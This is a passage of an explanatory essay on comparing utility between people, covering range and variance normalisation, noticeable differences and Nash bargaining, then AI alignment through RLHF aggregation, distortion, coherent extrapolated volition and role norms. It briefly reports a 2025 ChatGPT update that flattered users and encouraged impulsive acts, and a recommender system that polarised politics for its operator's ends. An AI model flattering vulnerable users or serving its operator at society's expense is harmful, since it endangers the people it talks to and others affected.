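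The best-known formula is the zero-one rule, which gives 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. Ada's original utilities of 10, 4 and 0 become 1, 0.4 and 0, and Ben's 0, 3 and 4 become 0, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying Ben's original numbers by ten no longer changes the result, because the rule divides by the gap between his highest and lowest utilities, which also grows tenfold.

The result still depends on which options we include. Suppose we add an option D that nobody would choose, worth −10 to Ada and 0 to Ben.

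| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, without D | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| Ben, without D | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | – |
| Sum, without D | 1 | 1.15 | 1 | – |
| Ada, with D | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben, with D | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, with D | 1 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 0 |

B wins until D is added, and then C wins. D doubles Ada's range, so each of her original points counts half as much. Her gain from moving from C to B therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.2, while Ben's loss stays at 0.25.

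Sen distinguished narrow versions of such rules, which rescale utilities within each decision, from broad versions, which rescale them once across everything people might face. With only two options, the narrow zero-one rule gives each person a 1 for the option they prefer and a 0 for the other, so it amounts to majority voting. In Pearce's kindergarten example, it would give four children an extra toy and let the fifth die. It would also produce Condorcet's cycle if used to compare X, Y and Z two at a time. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) prove that every narrow rule of this kind can produce such cycles.

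The broad version does much better in the kindergarten, because one more toy takes up a tiny part of a child's range and death a large part. But to use it, we would need to know what everyone thinks of every outcome they might face.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call adding zero-one utilities relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over gambles. They mainly changed independence, because that condition stops us from using comparisons with other options to tell how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

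Their replacement requires only that adding or removing a redundant option not change how the others rank. An option is redundant if there is a gamble over the remaining options that everyone finds exactly as good.

A simple case shows how this leads to equal weights. Suppose Ada and Ben both like option E as much as their favourite and option F as little as their least favourite. If the only options are A, C, E and F, swapping Ada's and Ben's preferences makes A and C change places, so a rule that ignores the names of people and options must rank A and C equally. They still tie when B is added back, because B is redundant: Ada and Ben each find it exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of E, a 35 per cent chance of C and a 25 per cent chance of F. If the social ranking is a weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem says, A and C can tie only if Ada's and Ben's zero-one utilities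 have the same weight.

Dhillon and Mertens prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets their conditions, even when no options like E and F are available. No gamble over A, B and C is as bad for Ada as option D, so D isn't redundant and the conditions allow it to change the ranking.

Karni and Weymark explain that differences in the zero-one numbers measure equivalent changes in a person's chance of getting their favourite option instead of their least favourite. Going from C to B is worth as much to Ada as a 40-percentage-point rise in that chance and is as bad for Ben as a 25-percentage-point fall in his, and the rule compares these two changes.

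### Hausman's argument

Most defenders of the zero-one rule say it is fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that preference theorists have to accept it whether it is fair or not.

On a preference theory, Ada's well-being depends only on how far the world matches her preferences. If she and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfaction. Someone who says that Ben's bottom is lower than Ada's must be thinking of something else, such as how bad he feels. The same reasoning applies to the top of their rankings.

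Hausman also argues from a change in preferences. Suppose Ada and Ben have different preferences, and each is at the bottom of their own ranking. Ada's preferences then change to match Ben's, and she is still at the bottom. Her preferences are completely unsatisfied both before and after the change, so a preference theorist should say that she is as badly off as she was. She now has the same preferences and position as Ben, so the two must be equally badly off, and they must have been equally badly off before the change as well.

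This fixes the ends of everyone's scale, and preferences over gambles fix the points between them. If someone's utility has no upper or lower limit, the scale has no end to fix, and Hausman thinks their utility then can't be compared with other people's.

In Hausman's version, the scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of. Adding D would therefore make no difference if Ada had already thought of it, but her score would depend on what she had imagined. Suppose the worst life she can imagine scores 0, the best scores 10, and her own scores 5, which puts her at 0.5 on the zero-one scale. If she then reads a novel about a paradise that would score 40, she falls to 0.125, although nothing else in her life has changed. The rule thus rates people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss, and better off if they are good at imagining misery. It also gives every creature with preferences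 the same range. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for a shrimp was about 3 per cent of the human range, but if shrimp have preferences of the kind that count, the zero-one rule would put it at 100 per cent.

Critics such as Sen and Rawls had objected to the rule because people at the same point in their rankings don't always seem equally well off. Hausman thinks the rule is the right way to compare how well satisfied people's preferences are, so he blames such results on the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction. He rejects that theory because benevolence and justice require comparisons of well-being, and the theory can give only unacceptable ones. Counting informed preferences would help with the novel, since a fully informed Ada would already know about the paradise, but Hausman thinks the rule would remain implausible.

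In a 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub denies that Hausman has shown the zero-one rule to be the only way to compare preferences. She adds that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible accounts of the good. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that other formulas can put preferences on one scale, but that isn't enough to answer Hausman. If another formula placed Ada's worst outcome above Ben's, he would ask what the difference between them consists in.

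A more promising reply is that a person's place in a ranking doesn't tell us everything about how satisfied her preferences are. Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, rejects the standard view that her place in the ranking and her degree of satisfaction are the same. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that we can make comparisons if we distinguish preferences from desires. Two people might both get what they rank highest, although one wanted it desperately and the other hardly cared. If the strength of a desire is a separate fact, as Greaves and Lederman suggest it might be, a theorist can use it to deny that everyone at the top is equally well off. Hausman's argument is therefore strong against theorists who use only rankings and gambles, but much weaker against those who also believe in strengths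 of desire.

### Variance normalisation

The zero-one rule depends only on each person's highest and lowest utilities, while variance normalisation uses their utilities for all the options. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

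| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum under the zero-one rule | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum under variance normalisation | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2 | 0 |

The zero-one rule picks Q, and variance normalisation picks P. Ada cares about little except getting P, while Ben sees two good options and two bad ones. Ben has a full-strength preference in four of the six pairs of options and Ada has a strong preference in only three, so the zero-one rule tends to give him more influence. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is about 0.43 for Ada and 0.5 for Ben, so it raises her numbers more than his.

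Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend variance normalisation as the best way to give everyone an equal say. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each theory fair influence, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. In one example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The zero-one rule treats a lie under the second theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so under that rule Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family.

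They also give two mathematical arguments. In one, a person's utilities for the options are the coordinates of a point. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the result, so the distance from a person's point to the nearest point with equal coordinates measures how much say that person has. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so giving everyone an equal say means giving everyone's utilities the same variance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports the zero-one rule.

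The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what anyone else prefers, and we give Ada's utilities slightly more weight. The results will then tend to be slightly better for her. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this expected improvement the same for everyone, when the improvement is measured on the method's own scales. If we consider only how likely the extra weight is to change the result, and not how much the change matters to her, we get a different formula, which equalises the average gap between pairs of options.

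These arguments are good reasons to prefer variance to range if we want to equalise influence. But variance normalisation also depends on which options we include. It ranks B first with Ada and Ben's original utilities, but adding D makes C win, as before, though only by 2.24 to 2.23. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore favour a broad version, which requires a probability for each set of options that people might face. People may disagree about those probabilities, so somebody has to choose which ones to use for everyone.

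### Exaggerated preferences

Under both formulas, Ada gains nothing by claiming that everything matters ten times as much to her, because the rescaling cancels the exaggeration. But she can gain by lying about where an option falls on her scale. With D available, the zero-one rule picks C, although she prefers B. If she claims that C is as bad for her as D, C's total falls from 1.5 to 1, and B wins.

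Ben can do something similar under variance normalisation. In the example with P, Q, R and S, an honest report gives him P, one of his least favourite options. If he pretends to dislike R as much as P, his reported utilities vary less, so rescaling gives Q more weight. Q then beats P by 2.43 to 2.35.

According to the online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator can be manipulated by people who lie about their utilities. An analyst could instead estimate utilities from choices people made for other reasons, which would give them less opportunity to lie but might be less accurate.

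### Just noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive as a unit of utility, and held that it counts the same for everyone. This unit doesn't depend on which options are available. Psychologists call such a step a just noticeable difference, and usually define it as the smallest change that a person detects 75 per cent of the time.

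Economists usually assume that someone who is indifferent between *x* and *y*, and between *y* and *z*, is also indifferent between *x* and *z*. Small differences are a problem for this assumption. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a coffee drinker who likes two spoons of sugar. She can't tell 2 spoons from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, but she may prefer 2 to 1.9. We can represent someone like her with a threshold, δ. Person i prefers x to y only if

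uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ.

If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, we must also multiply his threshold by ten, or we will predict choices that he doesn't make. The number of noticeable steps between two options therefore stays the same. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, conclude that ordinary choices contain enough information for unit comparisons. Those choices don't provide level comparisons, since knowing that Ada is three steps above her own starting point doesn't tell us where that point lies in relation to Ben's.

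We still need a reason to count everyone's steps equally. Edgeworth treated equal counting as a first principle that nobody could prove, but in 1975 Ng derived it from an axiom about majorities. Under this axiom, for a group with an even number of people, x is better for society than y if at least half prefer x and nobody prefers y. The rest may be slightly worse off in x, provided they can't notice it.

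Suppose half the group gains and the other half loses, and each change is just too small to notice. If the gains were slightly larger, people would notice them, and the change would be an improvement under the axiom. If the losses were slightly larger instead, it would be a worsening. Assuming that social welfare never jumps, the original change must leave it unchanged. We can now make two such changes in a group of four, writing 1 for the largest change that each person fails to notice.

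| | Ada | Ben | Cora | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Together, the two changes take two units from Dev and give two to Ada. Neither change affects social welfare, so the transfer doesn't either. The same argument works for any two people at any starting levels of utility. Moving units between people therefore never changes social welfare, so social welfare depends only on the sum of everyone's utility.

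Argenziano and Gilboa think that Ng's axiom comes close to assuming this result, because it already counts people and weighs noticeable changes against unnoticeable ones. It also approves of taking a cent from Ben without his noticing if Ada would notice the gain, which they think involves a feeling of deception. Their own axiom, Consistency, covers only changes that affect one person. It requires society to prefer such a change exactly when that person does. Society has a threshold of its own, δ₀, and a change that takes Ada exactly to her threshold must also take society exactly to δ₀. The same is true for Ben, whatever Ada has. For outcomes that differ by whole numbers of steps, this yields

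W = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ,

where c is a constant. Each person's utility is divided by their own threshold, so a step counts the same for everyone.

Consistency is easier to accept than Ng's axiom, but half of it is still controversial, namely the requirement that society ignore a change affecting only Ada if she can't notice it. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that without this requirement, society could give people unequal weights or use a rule that doesn't add utilities at all. They say it seems reasonable to treat a difference as unimportant if the only person it affects doesn't find it significant. That is plausible for a grain of sugar, but a parent may reasonably care about a little extra lead in her child's water even if the child can't taste it.

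Counting the differences each person notices gives sensible answers in some cases. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between a parking space and a shop, while other drivers hardly notice them. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day may not notice another dollar. We could therefore support reserved parking and progressive taxes without assuming that some people's needs matter more.

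The method gives a much less attractive answer when we share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and someone who knows nothing about wine. The connoisseur notices many steps between the two wines, so the method gives her the fine one. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the beginner could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it. If we add up steps over several years, it may be worth giving him some now so that both can enjoy it later.

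This reply helps only if he can learn, and it doesn't answer a deeper objection, that telling things apart isn't the same as caring about them. Suppose Ada can detect fifty grades of wine and reliably picks the better of any two, but doesn't much mind which she drinks. Ben can distinguish only five grades of pain between comfort and agony. If we count the steps that show up in their choices, improving Ada's wine from the worst grade to the best outweighs ending Ben's agony. Edgeworth could answer that he meant steps in pleasure rather than in flavour, and that the better wine may give Ada only a step or two more pleasure. This is a better unit, but we can't find it just by watching which bottle she picks. It also doesn't answer Jevons, because each of Ben's steps might be a thousand times as large as Ada's.

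### Bargaining without a common unit

We saw earlier that multiplying people's utilities together gives a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's unit. In Nash's theory of bargaining, we first subtract what each person would get if the talks failed, and then choose the agreement that maximises

(U_Ada − d_Ada) × (U_Ben − d_Ben).

The two values of d form the disagreement point. They also make it irrelevant where each person's zero lies, because adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities adds 100 to his d as well.

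Suppose Ada and Ben can share £100 if they agree on how to divide it, and each gets a point of utility per pound. If both get nothing when the talks fail, the product of their gains is highest when each takes £50. But if Ada could get £40 without Ben, her gain is only what she receives above £40, and the solution gives her £70 and him £30. The split is the same whether she could get the £40 because she worked harder than Ben, inherited a business, or could take it by force.

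The shape of people's utility functions also affects the split. Suppose neither Ada nor Ben has an alternative, but Ben is poor and the first few pounds matter most to him, so his utility is the square root of his money. The product is then highest when he gets about £33 and Ada gets £67. Ben settles for less because he is more afraid of going home with nothing. This is a believable account of how two people bargain, but dividing the money according to need would give Ben more than half. If we use Nash's rule as a standard of justice, we no longer have to compare units of utility, but we have to show that the disagreement point is fair.

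### Fairness or measurement

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that someone can give everyone's utility the same range or variance without believing that people's utilities really do vary by the same amount. She might think that they differ but that fairness requires us to treat them as equal, or that there is no fact about how they compare and people need an even-handed scale to reach agreement. The three disagree about whether giving theories an equal say has any bearing on how those theories really compare.

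Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they are making a normative judgement when they treat people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and they cite Robbins in support. List suggests scoring destitution 0 and plenty 1 for everyone. This is also normative, but it is easier to defend as a comparison of well-being, because destitution means going without food and shelter for everyone, whereas the worst option in a person's ranking may be anything from torture to a mild disappointment.

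The zero-one rule serves fairness in one way, by removing the utility monster's advantage. Suppose the monster and the ten people each care only about their own food, and any of them could get all 1,010 units. Each one's utility is then their share of the food, so total utility is 1 however we divide it. But this means the rule doesn't favour an equal division either, since it ranks giving everything to one of them level with giving all eleven the same amount.

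We can tell whether someone is using a rule to measure well-being or to share out influence by asking how they would respond to new evidence. Suppose we learned that Ben feels pain far more intensely than Ada does. Someone measuring their well-being would stretch the part of Ben's scale that concerns pain, but someone giving them an equal say could leave the scale unchanged. We do the same when we give every citizen one vote, even though an election matters more to some than to others.

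Giving everyone an equal say is reasonable when a town is choosing a design for its park, but it is a poor guide for a nurse with one dose of painkiller and two patients, Ada with a mild headache and Ben with a kidney stone. Under the narrow zero-one rule, each patient gets a 1 for having the dose and a 0 for going without, so the result is a tie. The broad version favours Ben if his pain takes up more of his range than Ada's headache takes up of hers, and Edgeworth's method favours him if the drug would bring him a greater number of noticeable steps of relief. To apply either of these, the nurse has to find out how much pain each patient is in.

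## Whose values an artificial agent should serve

If a hospital gave the nurse's job to a machine, someone would have to decide beforehand how it should choose between Ada and Ben. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) describes a more everyday case, a household robot that looks after a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't please all five at once. The toddler can't say what is good for her, the teenager may soon want something else, and the grandparent may no longer want what she wanted when she was well.

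### Decisions that come before the machine

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) argues that society has no single set of combined values for an AI system to act on. Some researchers hope to avoid imposing their own values by building systems that follow society's, but a designer still has to decide whose values to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

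Baum's main example is a self-driving car. Driving faster saves the passengers time but uses more energy, which is worse for nearly everyone else. If the car learns how to drive by watching its passengers, only they have standing. Even then, a passenger who cares about the environment may still drive fast, so a designer who records her driving will build a faster car than one who asks her how she ought to drive. Baum compares choosing the method that gives the better result to a nudge, because the designer has to judge which result is better.

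The designer can't leave these decisions to the machine. A system could hold a vote on who should have a vote, but somebody has to decide who takes part in that first vote. As Baum points out, American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. People could also influence such a system by changing the society it learns from. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum mentions fertility policy and even genocide as possible means.

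In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues society's goals. In one of their examples, Mark runs a social network and builds a recommendation system to keep people using it. The system succeeds but makes politics more polarised, and Mark doesn't mind. It serves him well even though it harms society, because most of the harm falls on other people.

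Korinek and Balwit don't expect society to agree on a complete ranking of outcomes. They propose that a system should follow the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. This resembles Sen's partial comparisons, although Sen looked for rankings that hold under many scales of utility rather than rankings that nearly everyone accepts. Like Sen's approach, theirs leaves some outcomes unranked, so the system gets no guidance where people disagree. Korinek and Balwit describe human rights as one way for a society to set down what is generally agreed while leaving other choices open. But a system that follows near-universal agreement can still override the few who dissent.

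### How training on human choices adds up preferences

Chatbot developers already combine many people's preferences, often without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the answer they prefer from each pair. The developer fits a reward score to these choices, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour.

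The usual way to fit the score assumes that people make more mistakes when they care less. If a rater's utilities for answers A and B are u(A) and u(B), the chance that the rater chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

where β measures how precise people's choices are. With β at 1, a rater who is indifferent chooses A half the time, and one who prefers it by 1 point chooses it about 73 per cent of the time.

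Suppose that 60 raters prefer A by 0.1 and 40 prefer B by 1.

| | Share choosing A, without errors | Share choosing A, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 raters who slightly prefer A | 100% | 52.5% |
| 40 raters who strongly prefer B | 0% | 26.9% |
| All 100 raters | 60% | 42.3% |

A wins if nobody makes a mistake, and B wins if people choose as the formula predicts. B has the higher sum of utilities, since its supporters gain 40 points in total and A's supporters would gain only 6. The mistakes help here because people who hardly care split almost evenly, so their choices nearly cancel out.

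But this works only if mistakes reflect strength of preference in the same way for everyone. Suppose the first 60 raters start reading the answers more carefully and choose A 73 per cent of the time, although they care no more than before. A's share rises to about 55 per cent, so A wins. The formula treats every rater's noise as equal in utility, so careful raters count for more than careless ones. This is close to Edgeworth's proposal to count just noticeable differences. Psychologists define such a difference as one that people detect 75 per cent of the time, and a gap of 1.1 points makes a rater choose the better answer at that rate. The formula also shares the proposal's weakness, because a tired rater may care a great deal about an answer and still click on the wrong one.

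With more than two answers, the result also depends on which ones the raters see. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the score, the method ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly chosen rival, as a Borda count does. Borda counts favour compromises that few people dislike over divisive answers, so critics say they reward blandness.

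The fitted scores are also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the 100 raters make no mistakes about A and B, and A wins by 60 to 40. We then add a paraphrase of B that almost everyone finds slightly worse than B. A beats each version of B 60 per cent of the time, but B beats A 40 per cent of the time and the paraphrase almost always, for an average of nearly 70 per cent. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen. Some developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the score. As Halpern and colleagues note, this ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first again but discards information about how strongly people feel.

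### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly such methods can do by the standard of average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 5 means that users in some population could get only a fifth of the achievable average utility.

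They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. They prove that if each user compares only one pair of answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, however many users take part. When β is 10, that is a factor of 5. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and it grows as people choose more precisely, because people who rarely make mistakes reveal which answer they prefer but almost nothing about how much they prefer it. The table above shows this effect. With those 100 raters, A takes the lead once β passes about 16. If we score each rater's less preferred answer as 0, A has an average utility of 0.06 and B has 0.4, so choosing A gives users less than a sixth of what they could have had.

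RLHF can do much worse than the minimum. Even without the requirement to stay close to the original model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large. With that requirement, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to show raters, it has no upper limit that depends on β alone. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers raters would choose at least half the time over those of any other permitted model, instead of fitting a score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about β/2 in all these settings, the lowest possible.

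These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much welfare existing chatbots lose. They also depend on the assumption that one user's points are worth the same as another's. Gölz and colleagues can therefore show that RLHF is a poor way to maximise the sum of users' points, but not that this sum is based on a correct comparison between people.

### Measuring a model by its effects on each person

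Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study who gains and who loses. They describe each option by a list of features and each person by the weights that person gives those features. A model's "impact" is the average amount of each feature it delivers, compared with choosing between the options at random.

Suppose answers differ only in brevity and warmth, and a model's impact is 2 more units of brevity and 1 more unit of warmth than random choice would deliver. If Ada's weights are 3 for brevity and −1 for warmth, she gains 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If Ben's are −1 and 4, he gains −1 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 2. Each person's gain is a weighted sum of the impact's components, and so is any weighted total of everyone's gains. The achievable impacts form a shape with flat sides and no dents, so it is easy to find the one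 with the highest total and then work out which model produces it.

Under this approach, if an RLHF model reproduces the choices that the score predicts, it has the same effect as picking a rater at random for each request and doing what that rater chose. With the 100 raters and β at 1, it would give answer A about 42 per cent of the time. (A model trained to get the highest score, as Gölz and colleagues assume, would always give B.) If raters make no mistakes and each is equally likely to judge any request, RLHF becomes what economists call a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person gets their way. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but a small group with very strong preferences can lose heavily to a majority that barely cares.

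A designer can also require that nobody's gain falls below some minimum, and maximise the total gain within that limit. This amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. If the minimum is zero, nobody can end up worse off than under random choice. For the single choice between A and B, a minimum of zero would force the model to toss a coin, because one group's gain is the other's loss. Over many requests, the model can do better by giving the strong supporters of B their way on this choice and the others their way on something they care about more.

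Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on data about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, answers from language models, and trolley problems, in which people choose whom a car should spare. For the language models, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters over 15 features. The utilitarian sum, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some raters worse off than random choice would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum prevented this but lowered the average gain, mostly because protecting a small number of people's preferences greatly reduced the gains of others. People wanted different things in the trolley and language model data, but mostly wanted the same things to different degrees in the kidney and food data. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible total in all four datasets, so its theoretical worst case didn't arise.

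The method makes it much easier to see whom a model harms. But Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate the strength of each person's preferences from that person's choices, using the same kind of formula as RLHF, so someone who answers more consistently seems to care more. Some of the differences in strength among the people who judged kidney cases may therefore reflect how much attention they paid.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) remove differences in overall strength of preference by rescaling each participant's weights to add up to 1. This resembles the rules that give everyone's utility the same range or variance, and it needs the same defence. Participants compared the long-run results of a transplant system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival afterwards, instead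 of choosing which of two patients should get a heart. Measured by the combined utility function, the current American policy achieves 66 per cent of what perfect foresight would allow, and a policy designed to maximise that function achieves 95 per cent. Much of that improvement is to be expected, because the current policy wasn't designed to maximise this function.

### Machines that serve preferences

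The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are and learn about them from how people behave. Russell intends the uncertainty to keep the machine under control. If people try to switch it off, it has evidence that it was about to do something they wouldn't like, which gives it a reason to let them.

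Russell would give everyone's preferences equal weight, but he sees that nobody would buy a robot that did so. In his example, Harriet comes home after a long day and asks her robot for dinner. It tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. This is what a utilitarian should want. A robot that served only Harriet would cook the dinner, but it might also help her cheat her neighbours. Korinek and Balwit's distinction therefore matters even for a machine designed to do good. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot favour its owner within limits that protect everyone else, but those limits can't come from the owner's preferences.

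Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, proposed a more ambitious approach in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful machine would work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as Korinek and Balwit quote him, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that coincide. This is an informed-preference theory for all of humanity, and it improves on RLHF by using people's considered views instead of quick choices between two answers.

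It also has the problems of informed preferences. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. If reflection led many people to conclusions like his, the machine would have to act on them, even though hardly anyone would have accepted them beforehand. Yudkowsky hoped that people who grew up together would become kinder, but Baum answers that groups can also make their members more hostile to outsiders. The result could depend on how long people reflect and whether they do it alone, and somebody has to decide both before the machine starts.

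### Must the machine add?

A machine that knew everyone's considered preferences would still need to combine them. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that it must add them. The essay applies Harsanyi's theorem with the machine's ranking in place of the moral ranking, and warns that a machine given a separate concern for equality might make a choice that every human opposes. The prioritarian planner in the earlier example made such a choice by picking the narrow gap when Ada and Ben both preferred the wide one.

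A comment on the essay offers a thought experiment. One agent gets a utility of 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another has the same utility function for staples. Without the machine they would fight, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning.

| | Paperclip lover | Staple lover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Paperclips for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
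| Staples for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both agents' utilities have the same range, so the zero-one rule changes nothing. The coin toss is the only peaceful option in the table that leaves both better off than fighting, but a machine that adds utilities ranks it no higher than making paperclips for certain. If the machine gave the paperclip lover even slightly more weight, it would have to make paperclips, and the staple lover would have good reason to stop anyone from building the machine.

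A defender of adding utilities can suggest tossing a coin to set the weights before switching the machine on, which gives both agents the same chances. The critic answers that the agents have then made the fair decision themselves, and the machine only carries out the result. This is Diamond's objection again, but Ben could only complain about being denied a fair chance, while the staple lover can sabotage the project. Designers therefore have a reason to care about bargaining even if Harsanyi was right about which outcomes are best.

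### Voting methods and agreed norms

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose openly how they handle human feedback, using what economists and political scientists know about voting. Developers have often recruited raters through online job marketplaces. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters the way some countries choose members of citizens' assemblies, so that the raters resemble the people the system will affect. They also suggest appointing representatives for small children and animals, and would consider other kinds of feedback, such as ratings or comments in people's own words.

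One of their examples shows how much the counting method can matter.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so a third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest one and picks B. All three methods have serious defenders. A developer can use social choice theory to see what each one gives up, but still has to decide what matters most. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (a different Baum), similarly argue that combining people's views only moves the moral judgement elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see.

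Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should be aligned with norms rather than preferences. The norms should suit each system's role and be ones that the people it affects could agree on. In their view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should help people pursue their own values, admit when it doesn't know what they want, leave hard choices to them, and refuse to help them hurt others.

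Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already works partly like this. Developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy. Those judgements need different treatment from tastes. Suppose most people say they would enjoy a model that writes stories copied from living authors. We can count their answers equally to learn what readers would enjoy, but those writers may deserve a veto over what the model should do. If most raters don't notice when a remark demeans a minority, adding more raters won't help, and it may be better to ask the people it demeans.

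This proposal doesn't require a common scale of utility, and strangers who disagree about the good life can often still agree on a rule. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that a pooled sample of preferences could blur the norms of different professions. For example, nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient, while doctors emphasise accurate diagnosis. But Li also warns that consultation burdens the communities consulted and works best for those that are already well organised.

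People may not agree on the norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that we can ask what people would agree to if they negotiated, and that those who disagree can often use different systems. Both answers work well for personal assistants, where one user's choices may do little harm to other people. They work less well for a system that allocates hearts, because everyone on the waiting list depends on the same system. Adopting a norm such as "treat the sickest first" still involves comparing people's utilities, because it means deciding that being worse off matters more than having more to gain. What people would agree to also depends on what they could get without an agreement, as in Nash's theory of bargaining.

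Role norms therefore seem to be the better guide for an assistant that serves one person at a time, but a poor substitute for comparing utility between people when they compete for the same thing. An assistant still needs a norm for how to respond to a user who wants most, at that moment, to die.

### A user who wants to die

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. They probably include teenagers in a sudden crisis, adults who have been depressed for years and patients with weeks to live, and a chatbot often can't tell which of them is writing. So even a rule for private conversations affects many people whose interests differ.

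A system that tried only to please the user could be dangerous. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too ready to agree with people. The company said the model had validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and it thought training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Someone who feels hopeless may approve of an answer that agrees with them, even though one that disagreed would serve them far better.

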